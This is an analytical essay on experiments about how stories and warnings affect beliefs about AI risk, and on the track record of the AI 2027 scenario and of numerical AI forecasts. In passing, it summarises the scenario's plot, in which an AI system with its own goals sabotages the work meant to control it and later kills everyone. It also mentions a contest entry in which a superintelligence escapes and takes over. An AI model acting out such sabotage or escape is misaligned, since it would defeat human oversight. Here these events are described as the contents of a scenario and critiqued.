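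The researchers included a dummy argument that was presented as a reason to fear AI but only argued that AI would contribute a lot to music. People rated it the third most compelling of the eleven arguments, but it was the third worst at raising their estimates. A reader who calls a text compelling may therefore just mean that it makes sense. In an earlier round, the researchers listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while only 7 raised them. Stories about AI disasters rarely list reasons the disaster might not happen, so readers have to think of those themselves.

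The argument that experts are worried did worst. A commenter on the results plausibly attributed this to the text, which suggested that experts put the risk at around 5%. Someone who started at 24% would have good reason to lower their estimate after reading that, even if the warning made the danger seem more respectable.

### A vivid scenario for AI experts

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, randomly assigned 111 AI experts, most of them academic researchers, to read one of four short texts. The first was from *Situational Awareness*, an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, which Field included as a vivid scenario set in the near future. The second was by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook. The third was Bill Joy's warning about new technologies, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". The fourth, included for comparison,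 was a WIRED article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction.

The experts rated nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", from 1 to 5 before and after reading. Their answers moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. Those who read Aschenbrenner's scenario reacted much like those who read the WIRED article. The experts found Russell's excerpt the most convincing of the four.

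Field suggests that experts' views are too settled for a short text to shift. That may be true, but this survey was too small to tell. Only 87 people reached the questions after the reading, about 22 for each text. If individual changes varied by about 0.8 points around the average, the uncertainty on the difference between two texts is nearly half a point either way. The survey therefore couldn't have detected an effect as large as the quarter of a point in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted took part, and those with strong opinions about AI risk may have been the most willing.

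None of the researchers discussed here gave readers *AI 2027* itself. Field's survey and the small test of a story about a US-China crisis are probably the closest they came to a randomised test of it, but neither is very close. Field's experts read for less than five minutes and were not asked for a probability. Readers of the crisis story gave probabilities, but only for cooperation between governments.

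A good test of whether the plot of *AI 2027* affects readers' probability estimates would compare two groups. One would read the scenario, and the other would read an essay of the same length that makes the same claims without the plot. Comparing the scenario's readers only with people who read nothing would not isolate the effect of the plot, because *AI 2027* also contains arguments and figures, and a reader who changes her mind because of the figures has not been misled by a story. Both groups should give probabilities for events that the scenario describes and for events that it leaves out. If the plot itself affects the estimates, the scenario's readers should give higher probabilities than the essay's readers for the events it describes.

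### What makes people worry

Tabi Ward and colleagues had 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read a short story about one AI risk: biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots or the design of chemical weapons. Each story came in two versions, one about a single victim and the other about the scale of the problem, with statistics. Participants rated their concern about AI risks before and after reading.

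Readers' concern rose after every story, but it rose more after stories with a single victim. Readers also found those stories more vivid, and the researchers attributed the larger increase to vividness. This is plausible, but they did not vary vividness separately from the number of victims. A story about one person might worry readers more for another reason, such as reminding them of somebody they know.

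The most effective story was about the victim of a nerve agent that an AI system had designed. It was set in an invented future, while the other stories came from news reports. An invented story can therefore be at least as worrying as the news, which fits the weak effect of fiction labels in earlier experiments. But a nerve agent is more frightening than faulty facial recognition, so the comparison can't show whether the fictional setting made any difference.

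A single victim is poor evidence of how common a harm is, and readers could learn more about that from the versions with statistics. If readers had adjusted their concern to the size of the problem, those versions might have been expected to do better. Ward's result is useful to someone who wants to alarm the public, but it also gives anyone who wants to know how much to worry a reason to look for the statistics. Extinction has no victims yet, so a campaigner who wants to warn about it through one victim's story has to invent the victim.

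In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms, for example by saying that a model "thinks", affects readers' views. It made little difference. To check that reading a text in one sitting could change anyone's views at all, they also gave 97 people a "Doomsday" packet with excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks.

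They report the results as Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are if the reading changed people's views with how probable they are if it didn't. A factor of 10 in favour of a change means the data are ten times as probable if views changed as if they didn't.

| Belief | Result after the Doomsday packet | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|
| AI is good for society | Fell | about 147,000 in favour of a change |
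| Safety testing works | Fell | about 37 in favour of a change |
| AI will replace human workers | Little or no change | about 7 in favour of no change |
| People may lose control of AI | Inconclusive | – |

Readers clearly came away with a darker view of AI. It's odd that this didn't show up more clearly in the questions about losing control, since the packet was about catastrophic risks. Ninety-seven people may have been too few to detect a small effect, or the articles may have made people feel worse about AI in general without changing what they expected it to do. The data can't separate these explanations, but if the second is right, alarm isn't a reliable sign that people have understood a particular danger.

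The result on safety testing is weaker than its Bayes factor suggests, because participants answered different questions before and after the reading. If the later questions were harder to answer optimistically, confidence would have fallen even if the reading had no effect. The other 718 participants answered the same two sets of questions before and after a more neutral reading, so a comparison with them would help, but the reported test covers only the Doomsday group. Hou and colleagues asked the question about society in the same words both times, so that result doesn't have this problem, though some participants may have guessed what the researchers expected.

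### Nearer dates

In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether people worry more about a danger that is two years away than about one that is decades away. Their experiment included 2,440 American adults. One group read nothing about dates. The others read that experts expected AI capable of replacing people in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, to arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060.

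According to the abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), the nearer dates generally didn't make people more concerned about job losses. They also didn't increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Together, the three warnings did raise concern compared with no warning, but support for the policies stayed the same.

UC Merced's press release *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) adds that when the researchers looked at each date separately, only 2060 significantly raised worry, perhaps because it seemed more credible. This doesn't show that 2060 worried people more than 2026 did, because one group can pass a statistical threshold that another just misses even when the two hardly differ.

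Ord feared that people would hear a named year as a deadline. Participants in this experiment seem to have paid little attention to the year, at least on the day. Menon and Zhang questioned them only once, so their survey can't show whether anyone remembered the year later.

### Killer robots and campaign messages

Some of the best-known research on science fiction and AI concerns weapons that choose their own targets. Campaigners for a ban call them "killer robots", and newspapers illustrate the subject with pictures from films. Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young write on Good Authority, a political science website, that people often assume fiction influences this debate but that hardly anyone had tested it, so they ran a survey experiment, published in 2018.

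People who said they had seen a lot of science fiction films were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons, according to the summary quoted by Bleeding Cool, a comics and film news site. Among the keenest fans, but not in the sample as a whole, opposition was stronger still when the questions about films came first.

The link between viewing and opposition doesn't show that films cause opposition, because nobody assigned people to watch films. Fans may differ from other people in age, politics or knowledge of technology. Other surveys that found science fiction viewing predicts attitudes to AI, gene editing and biotechnology have the same weakness. The effect of question order is better evidence, since it suggests that reminding fans of the films can change their later answers. But this effect appeared in one subgroup and not overall, which makes it more likely than most to be a fluke.

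Even if the effect is real, it concerns whether people *want* such weapons, not how likely they think an accident is.

In a separate survey, however, Carpenter found that support for a campaign to ban the weapons was the same whether the question called them "killer robots" or "fully autonomous weapons". She concluded that the weapons themselves frighten people, not the name. This agrees with Hou and colleagues' finding that human-sounding language hardly mattered. A single phrase may remind people of a film without making them think about its plot.

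Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested which warnings might get people to act, for example by signing a petition. They used three short messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans each answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and the least compelling of four messages.

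Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst overall. According to the abstract, this held in every demographic group, but existential risk came second to last in some groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

This ranking doesn't necessarily contradict Hoes and Gilardi, whose extinction headlines did have an effect, because a ranking can't show whether a message works. Suppose that 5% of people would sign a petition without any message, 8% after a message about extinction and 12% after one about jobs. The extinction message would rank below the jobs message but would still raise the number of signatures by more than half. An extinction message could also rank last because it puts people off. To find out, the researchers would have had to show some people one message and others none, and count the signatures.

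The ranking also doesn't measure whether people believe that AI could cause extinction. Someone convinced that it will may still find a message about her children's safety more compelling, because she can imagine doing something about it.

Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilise the public, and they give several reasons why extinction is a poor theme for doing so. People avoid thinking about death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they have no experience of anything like an AI takeover. They argue that *AI 2027* feels unrealistic to readers who don't intuitively grasp the exponential growth it describes. These are reasonable guesses, but the test used short messages and can't distinguish between them.

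The message most like a story, in which someone says that AI was a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real, was one of the worst-scoring. It pulled down the average for the whole mental health theme. This appears to conflict with Ward's results, which suggest that a message with an individual victim should do well. But one sentence gives a reader little time to picture the person, let alone become absorbed. Ward also measured concern after reading, whereas Trippenbach and colleagues asked people to choose between warnings.

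### Stories about the reader's own future

Stories about the reader might have more effect than stories about strangers. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, built a system that helps people write about their own lives in an imagined future. Participants first fill in a form about themselves. The system then writes an opening that fits their circumstances, predicts how the imagined event would affect them, and suggests the next few words whenever they pause. The writing takes six or seven minutes.

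One experiment, with 1,007 participants, was about cuts to science funding, and those who used the system to write about that future described a 14-month wait for a medical specialist. The other, with 894 participants, was about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted daily life. Neither was about AI risk. In each experiment, one comparison group read a story by an expert, and the other used the same system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

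| Outcome | Topic | Compared with reading an expert's story | Compared with unrelated writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| How close the risk feels | Science funding | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| | Satellites | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Support for the policy | Science funding | 0.16 | 0.10 (may be chance) |
| | Satellites | 0.54 | 0.67 |

The numbers are in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary. A difference of 0.36 is about the average effect of a story on beliefs in Braddock and Dillard's pooled results. With a difference of 0.90, a randomly chosen person who had used the system to write about the risk would score higher than a randomly chosen person in the comparison group about 74% of the time.

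Both risks felt much closer to people who had written about them, but only the satellite experiment produced a large change in what they wanted governments to do. Ashkinaze and colleagues think this is because people had firmer opinions about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage in the previous two years. They didn't vary how firm people's opinions were, so this remains a guess. If they are right, personal stories about AI may change fewer policy views as AI becomes a more familiar political issue.

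The comparison with the experts' stories doesn't quite isolate the effect of personalisation. In the science experiment, the expert's story was about a girl whose cancer was cured, while the participants wrote about a long wait for treatment. People who feel differently after these two stories may be reacting to good or bad news rather than to personalisation.

For the main outcomes, participants said whether they could imagine the effects on their lives and whether the issue felt relevant to them. They were not asked to estimate any probabilities. Someone who discovers that her bank card relies on satellites has learned something true about how much an attack would hurt her, but nothing about whether anyone is planning one. In Carroll's experiments, people who imagined an outcome also came to think it more likely, so the system may well have changed participants' probability estimates too.

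Details did not always help. Some participants said that the 14-month wait made the consequences easier to picture, while others found it unbelievable. In the satellite experiment, 29 of 78 substantive complaints were that the story was implausible, and one person called it "a bit too doomsday to be believable". The system also added a call to an aunt who had died. This is consistent with the older finding that details make an event seem more likely only when they fit. But policy views changed more in the satellite experiment, where such complaints were more common, so a story can seem far-fetched to some readers and still persuade on average.

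Ashkinaze and colleagues used a writing system to make a danger feel closer and increased support for a policy, while Menon and Zhang gave people a nearer date and did not increase support. These findings can both hold, because a date is only one way of making a danger feel close. A person who reads that AI will replace workers in 2026 still has to work out what would happen to her own job, which the writing system helped people to imagine.

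### A before-and-after survey at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the most striking figures on probability, which are also the hardest to interpret. In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. After about 13 minutes, he discussed objections with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, and then took questions. Before and after the event, audience members estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Among the 89 people whom Kestin and Soares could match across both surveys, the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

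The rise in the median from 50% to 70% makes the change sound larger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, and these medians are the midpoints of "40–60%" and "60–80%". The median of 89 answers is the 45th in order, so it is 50% if 44 people answer above 60%, and 70% if one more person does. The average is more informative here, and it rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 (61%) didn't change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

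Kestin and Soares calculate a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the rise, comparing the theory that best fits the observed 29 increases and 6 decreases with the theory that people who changed their answers were equally likely to go up or down. This is good evidence that the rise wasn't luck, but it doesn't show what caused it. There was no control group, and people who have just listened to a speaker for an hour may feel some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll. Those who disliked the talk may also have been less willing to fill in the second survey. About 180 people attended, and 40 of those who answered beforehand gave no matching answer afterwards.

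The audience members had also chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Their median before the talk was 50%, ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023, so the results don't describe the public. Soares was also measuring the effect of his own talk. This doesn't cast doubt on the counts, which anyone could check, but an independent researcher might have added a control group or asked again a month later.

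The people who knew least about the subject changed the most.

| How much they had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers may have had good reasons to change their minds, since they were hearing many of the arguments for the first time. But the groups had started with similar estimates, so the newcomers ended with higher ones than the self-described experts. Either the experts had already taken the arguments into account, or they knew of objections that didn't come up, or ten people were too few to show anything.

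People answering the question also had to assume that AI companies would carry on largely unimpeded by outsiders. An answer of 70% therefore depends on that assumption, and doesn't mean the person thinks AI will probably destroy humanity. Someone who gives 70% if nobody intervenes and 20% if governments do, and who thinks the two cases equally likely, would have an overall estimate of 45%.

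## How narrative and numerical forecasts of AI have fared

Experiments on readers can show that a text changes what people expect, but only comparing forecasts with events can show whether those expectations became more accurate. Several AI forecasts are now old enough to check, and people argue most about *AI 2027*.

### How the authors wrote *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published the scenario *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025. It follows OpenBrain, an invented American company that builds a series of AI systems, each of which helps develop the next. China steals one of them. By the spring of 2027 OpenBrain has a system that outperforms its best programmers, and by September it has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human and has goals of its own. Researchers find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging the work meant to keep it under control, and in October a whistleblower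 leaks their memo to the New York Times.

The company and the government then have to decide whether to keep using it. In the "race" ending, they do, and AI kills everyone by about mid-2030. In the "slowdown" ending, they hold back, and people stay in control.

According to its website, the AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and continuing until it reached an ending. It then discarded that draft and repeated the process. More than 100 people commented on drafts. Daniel Kokotajlo said in an interview for jasmi.news, *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, that the project took five people more than half a year of full-time work. The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

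When the plot reached the strangest parts of 2027, the team stopped writing and played war games to get ideas. In one game, somebody suggested using very capable AI to build a working lie detector. The players soon saw that two governments could use it to check each other's compliance with a treaty. A president could also use it to test officials for loyalty, which in the game led to a coup and a countercoup. Kokotajlo says his team hadn't thought about any of this beforehand. That is a good reason to play such games, but it isn't evidence of how likely working lie detectors are.

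The authors wrote the race ending first, following what seemed most plausible to them at each step. They then went back to the fork and asked what would most likely have to happen for people to stay in control. The second ending therefore answers a conditional question, and the two buttons on the website don't mean that the endings are equally likely. The authors say that neither ending is a recommendation.

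AI 2027 was fairly open about its uncertainty, at least for readers who opened the expandable notes. Its forecasts for 2025 and 2026 mostly extended existing trends in computing power and test scores. During 2027, its fictional AI systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at everything. According to the notes, this could plausibly happen about five times faster or slower, so a year of plot could take anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

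### What the year in the title meant

The *AI 2027* team considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their median estimates were later. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028 and that other members of the team, himself included, had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. He suggested treating the story as "an 80th percentile fast scenario", which means there was roughly a one-in-five chance that events would move at least that quickly.

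AI Futures Project has since published a record of the median dates that Kokotajlo and Lifland gave for AGI over the years.

| When they gave the estimate | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | – | 2050 |
| December 2022 | 2027 | – |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
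| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Some of the medians in the table are reconstructions. The 2070 figure, for example, is Lifland's guess at Kokotajlo's median when Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance by 2040. Even so, the table shows that the "delay" people later argued about is small compared with the earlier shifts. Kokotajlo's median came forward by about 43 years between 2018 and 2022, and has since gone back by about four. Lifland's came forward by 29 years and went back by four. Neither man's median was 2027 when they published AI 2027.

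Shifting an estimate by decades can be reasonable, since AI changed a lot over that time. But anyone who planned a career around either man's 2021 median would have had to revise the plan more than once.

### From likeliest year to doomsday

*AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), an Inc. article, wrongly reported that Kokotajlo had predicted the end of the world for April 2027. In the scenario, that is when OpenBrain has just built its superhuman programmer, and it is the last month that the authors considered fairly robust. Extinction comes three years later, and in only one of the endings.

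Other reports were more careful but still gave a misleading impression. The Guardian's story, which the Irish Examiner ran as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, mentions that 2027 was a "most likely" guess and that some of the team had longer timelines. But it then contrasts 2027 with the early 2030s for AI that can code by itself, and gives 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) called 2027 a central estimate, which is closer to what people mean by a median.

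Some of the gap came from comparing a mode with a median, as the group complained, and some came from mixing up two people. Reporters attributed the results on the group's new forecasting website to Kokotajlo, but the site opened with the settings of Lifland, who expects AGI about four years later than Kokotajlo does. The milestone had also changed. The 2025 forecast concerned a "superhuman coder", able to do any programming task that the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, only much faster and more cheaply. The newer model forecasts an "automated coder", defined by whether the leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. A company might reach one milestone well before the other.

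Kokotajlo had tried to prevent the confusion. The Independent quotes his post explaining that the team had expected AGI later than 2027 when the scenario came out, and had since moved its estimates slightly later. On 22 November 2025 the authors also added a paragraph to the scenario's front page saying that they didn't know when AGI would arrive and that 2027 had been the single year they thought most likely. The "delayed" headlines still appeared about six weeks later.

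AI 2027 originally explained in a footnote how its scenario related to its forecast. A commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's post *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* quotes the footnote: "This scenario depicts something like our mode." Mowshowitz follows the subject closely, but even he got the history slightly wrong. His post attributes Kokotajlo's move to a 2028 median to events after publication, whereas the group's record dates the move to February 2025. The group is partly to blame for the confusion, because it put a year in the title and the word "mode" in a footnote, and most people saw only the title.

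### A thriller with an appendix

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a well-known sceptic about current AI, read part of the AI 2027 scenario in draft, and its authors thank him for feedback. He was not persuaded. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, he calls it a very effective work of fiction and says that its narrative technique, more than any forecasting, makes it convincing.

Marcus's best examples come from the points where the plot needs a scientific breakthrough. Agent-2 improves because three huge data centres full of its copies produce training data day and night. Marcus replies that programmers can generate and check endless maths problems, but nobody knows how to generate reliable data about, say, a drone war between India and Pakistan. When Agent-3 arrives, the story moves to the White House, and the reader learns about the system from the president's briefing rather than from an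 account of how it was built. A novelist would do the same, since readers accept a machine more easily if the president already believes in it.

This is a fair criticism of the main text, because the confident narration hides how much of the plot depends on inventions nobody has made yet. The lack of blueprints doesn't make the prediction false, since forecasters can't describe an invention before somebody makes it.

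Marcus then tried to quantify his doubts. He imagined eight independent steps, each with a 5% chance, and multiplied the probabilities to get about 1 in 26 billion. He thought he was being generous. At 50% for each step, the answer is 1 in 256, and at 80% it is about 1 in 6, so the result depends almost entirely on a figure that Marcus made up.

Marcus's calculation also makes the bad assumption that the steps are independent. By his own account, a delay in one step pushes back the rest of the timeline, so the steps will probably all be late together if AI arrives late. The calculation is a reasonable warning against believing that the exact plot will happen on its exact dates, but it doesn't show that disaster by some similar route is as unlikely as he says.

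He was kinder about the timelines supplement, which he called thoughtful. He thought it showed that superhuman coding *could* arrive in 2027. But he also noticed that only one of the three forecasts in its opening graph gave even a 50% chance of that happening by 2027, which someone who read only the story would not have guessed.

Marcus also made checkable predictions. He doubted that reliable agents would be advancing AI research by the end of 2025, and expected systems like Agent-1 to spend years as demonstrations that still needed debugging. The second prediction looks wrong for programming, because engineers were routinely using AI agents by 2026.

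Kokotajlo has responded to the charge of writing science fiction by saying that the aim was different. He told jasmi.news that most fiction exists to entertain or to prove a point, and is dangerous to learn from because its writers aren't trying to represent reality correctly. He and his colleagues were trying to guess what would happen. Alexander later changed the style, but the events remained their best guess. Kokotajlo agreed that the chance of "literally this scenario" was extremely small, but said he expected broad similarities.

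A story written as a best guess differs from one written for fun in its author's intent, which readers can't see in the text. The two could even match word for word. The best guess would give readers some evidence about what informed people expect, provided they knew who had written it and why. But both stories would be equally vivid, and the experiments on imagination give no reason to think that an author's good motive protects readers from the effects of vividness.

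The authors also had to rely on their sense of what sounds realistic. They held a contest for alternative scenarios and received about 15 entries, mostly of low quality. Kokotajlo said he marked entries down for implausibility, including one in which life went on as normal until a superintelligence suddenly escaped and took over, and another in which a speech by the Pope led to global government. He may well have been right about both, but Bostrom thought people underrate endings like sudden takeover because they make poor stories. Nobody has scored Kokotajlo's sense of plausibility separately from his forecasts.

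### A curve that reaches infinity

The scenario came with research supplements, which made it look more solid than an ordinary story. The most detailed critique of the supplements came from titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist who went through the timelines model's code.

One version of the model starts from time horizons, a measure developed by the research organisation METR. An AI system with a time horizon of one hour can complete, at a set success rate, tasks that take a skilled person an hour. Horizons had been doubling every few months. The forecasters gave substantial weight to a "superexponential" curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

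Suppose that the horizon is 15 minutes and the first doubling takes 4.5 months. The next takes 4.05 months, the next about 3.6, and so on. The time needed for an unlimited number of doublings is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

On this curve the horizon becomes infinite in less than four years. The starting value doesn't appear in the sum, so the result would be the same for an AI that could only manage tasks of 15 nanoseconds. The model stopped using the curve once it reached the skill level in question, so it didn't forecast that an AI would do infinitely long tasks. But a curve with this shape pulls the forecast towards the next few years almost regardless of how capable AI is today.

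titotal also showed that several other curves fit the past data about equally well, and that they put superhuman coding anywhere from within a year to never. The essay *The practical value of flawed models* repeats two further complaints: a curve that the team had been showing the public wasn't the one in its simulations, and the dates in one part of the model differed greatly from the curve-fitting that was supposed to support them.

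In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, the forecasters conceded several mistakes but defended their growth curve. They argued that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would, by definition, have an infinite time horizon, so time horizons must at some point grow faster than exponentially if AI is ever to reach that level. They had given such growth a 45% weight and now thought it should have been higher.

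The argument is clever, but it supports a much weaker claim than the model needed. It implies that the curve must eventually bend upwards if such an AI is possible, but it doesn't establish when the bend begins or why each doubling should take 10% less time than the last. The forecasters agreed that many curves fit the same points.

The forecasters paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. In the time-horizon model with Lifland's settings, the corrections and some smaller improvements moved the median for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of one by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. The forecasters called this normal and said that a flawed model combined with intuition ("vibes") was better than intuition alone.

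That is probably true for the people who built the model. Lifland never fully trusted it. In April 2025, its two versions gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for the arrival of a superhuman coder, but his own median was 2030 because he thought the model might be leaving things out. A reader who saw a graph with a peak in 2027 couldn't make that adjustment so easily, and may have come away more confident than Lifland was.

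According to the AI Futures Project record, Kokotajlo's median was already 2027 at the end of 2022, and the team began the first draft of the scenario in January 2024. Lifland first mentions early versions of the timelines model in December 2024. The model may have made the authors more or less confident in 2027, but it can't be the source of the year. Readers who took the supplements as the calculation behind the story were therefore partly wrong about which came first.

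### The authors grade themselves

The AI Futures Project later graded its predictions for 2025 and concluded that events had moved at about 65% of the pace in the scenario. It has since raised that figure.

If progress continued at 65% of the predicted pace, the superhuman programmer that the scenario predicted within two years of publication would take about 37 months and arrive in the spring of 2028. That would be fairly close for a scenario that many people called absurd. The actual delay could be shorter or longer, because the scenario predicts that progress will speed up sharply in 2027, and nobody has yet been able to test that part.

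Scoring the pace is also more lenient than scoring each claim as true or false. If something predicted in April 2025 to happen by December happens in April 2026 instead, the prediction was wrong, and Brier's method would count it as such. On the pace measure, eight months' worth of progress took twelve, so the forecast gets 67%. Both methods are legitimate, but a scenario could score 67% on pace even if every dated claim in it failed.

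Grading the scenario also requires choosing which claims to count. In the scenario, 2026 is the year OpenBrain earns $35 billion, the US stock market rises by 30%, and 10,000 people attend a protest against AI in Washington. JD Vance wins the 2028 presidential election, a prediction that Kokotajlo says was simply the best guess of people the team asked. Giving all of these the same weight as the claims about AI research would produce a rather odd measure of the forecast, but a grader who left them out would need a reason that didn't depend on whether they came true.

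The group had an obvious interest in a good mark. It published its grading, so others can repeat the exercise, but the result would be more trustworthy if an outsider had chosen the claims and the weights in April 2025.

The authors have continued to update their forecasts. In August 2026, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that their timelines had become slightly shorter and that they felt somewhat more confident. The update was late partly because the group had been finishing *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal that, as Rodriguez and Cox (2026) stress, is not a prediction.

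### Kokotajlo's earlier success, and three novelists

People took *AI 2027* seriously partly because Kokotajlo had written a similar scenario before. In August 2021, when hardly anyone outside the field had talked to a chatbot, he published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year account that grew out of a writing workshop and took him perhaps two months of half-time work. AI Futures Project credits it with predicting AI systems that reason step by step, gains from letting them compute for longer before answering, sweeping controls on chip exports, and training runs costing $100 million.

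Astral Codex Ten says that Kokotajlo "got it all right" but also lists exceptions. He predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports in mid-2024 and that AI would beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. The wave of AI propaganda he expected hadn't arrived by April 2025. Two of these three errors involved events that came sooner than he predicted, so he didn't always expect things too early.

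Alexander was working with Kokotajlo when he wrote this, and he gave no count of claims or probabilities. He also slightly overstated the achievement by dating the post to two years before ChatGPT, when the gap was about 15 months. Still, most of the correct predictions are specific enough that a hostile reader would have to concede them.

A harder problem is that people remember this forecast because it did well. Suppose that 30 knowledgeable people had each written a scenario in 2021, and that each had an independent 5% chance of doing as well as Kokotajlo. The chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%, and people would now be reading that successful scenario. Kokotajlo thinks dozens of people could have matched him, but he also points out that very few wrote anything down, which weakens the objection considerably. If there were only three such scenarios, the chance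 would be about 14%.

In 2022 Arb Research, a forecasting consultancy, scored old predictions by Isaac Asimov, Robert Heinlein and Arthur C. Clarke. Holden Karnofsky, who had commissioned the work, titled his essay on the results *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022).

These three are among the most famous science-fiction writers of the twentieth century, and Clarke is famous partly for predictions that came true, so a sample of forgotten writers from the same magazines might have done worse. The choice of claims matters just as much, because a scorer has to separate what a writer seriously predicted from what he needed for a plot. Asimov, for example, wrote about robots with positronic brains without expecting anybody to build one. Some predictions also deserve little credit because they will probably be right, such as a prediction that people will still use aeroplanes in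 fifty years.

Even a fair percentage of correct claims can't be turned into a calibration score, because novelists rarely say how sure they are. If half of a writer's predictions come true, he did much better than he expected if he gave each one a 10% chance, but much worse if he was certain of them all. Scoring such predictions gives better evidence about whether well-informed people can foresee anything decades ahead than about whether to trust a particular story.

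### Forecasters with numbers did badly too

Forecasters can give probabilities instead of stories. The 0.38% chance of extinction that the philosopher Carissa Véliz cites is the superforecasters' figure from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. The tournament's 89 superforecasters and 80 experts spent months trying to change each other's minds about threats to humanity. The AI experts' median for extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' figure, and the debate did little to close the gap.

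The dates for some of the tournament's shorter-term questions have now passed. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) compares the forecasts with what happened on four measures of AI progress.

| What AI achieved by mid-2025 | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Result on MATH, a set of competition maths problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
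| Result on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Result on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' 2.3% forecast gets a Brier score of about 1.91, where 2 is the worst possible. The experts score 1.67, and a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.5.

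Four questions on related subjects are a short record. If AI turns out to be surprisingly good at maths, a forecaster who missed one of these will probably miss the others, so the misses are closer to one big mistake than to four separate ones. But both groups erred in the same direction, and the superforecasters, who had the best general records, erred by more. That weakens the main reason for preferring their estimate of extinction risk.

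The institute found little connection between how accurate people were on the short-term questions and how likely they thought extinction was, so the short-term results are little evidence that the more worried experts are right about extinction. Someone can underestimate AI's progress in mathematics and still be right that people will keep control of AI.

"What 2026 Looks Like" seems to have been more accurate about the same years than the tournament's forecasts were. The comparison is unfair, though, because Kokotajlo's post is a single success chosen in hindsight, while the tournament's organisers collected everyone's forecasts in advance and kept the ones that proved badly wrong.

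Newer forecasts differ by more than a decade. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median years for AGI of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. On Metaculus, a forecasting website open to anyone, the median for the first general AI system was October 2032 as of July 2026. In 2020, the median had been roughly half a century away. The July 2026 median for "weakly general" AI was August 2028, whereas Lifland's answer to that question in 2020 had been 2041.

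Much of the gap between the 2032 and 2050 forecasts comes from how they define AGI. The institute asked its panel about AI that outperforms even very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, a stricter test than the one on Metaculus. Its dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the experts' median probability of that was 80%. An expert whose answers matched both medians would therefore give only a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so a headline saying "experts expect AGI in 2050" would be wrong. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the institute adds that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

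A figure such as 0.38% looks more exact than a story about OpenBrain, but it is harder to criticize because nobody can find the faulty step in a panel's median. titotal could find a bug in the timelines model because its code was public, and Marcus could object to Agent-2's training data because the story included the data's source. Two people who disagree can also use a dated scenario to find the month when their expectations diverge, as Kokotajlo recommends.

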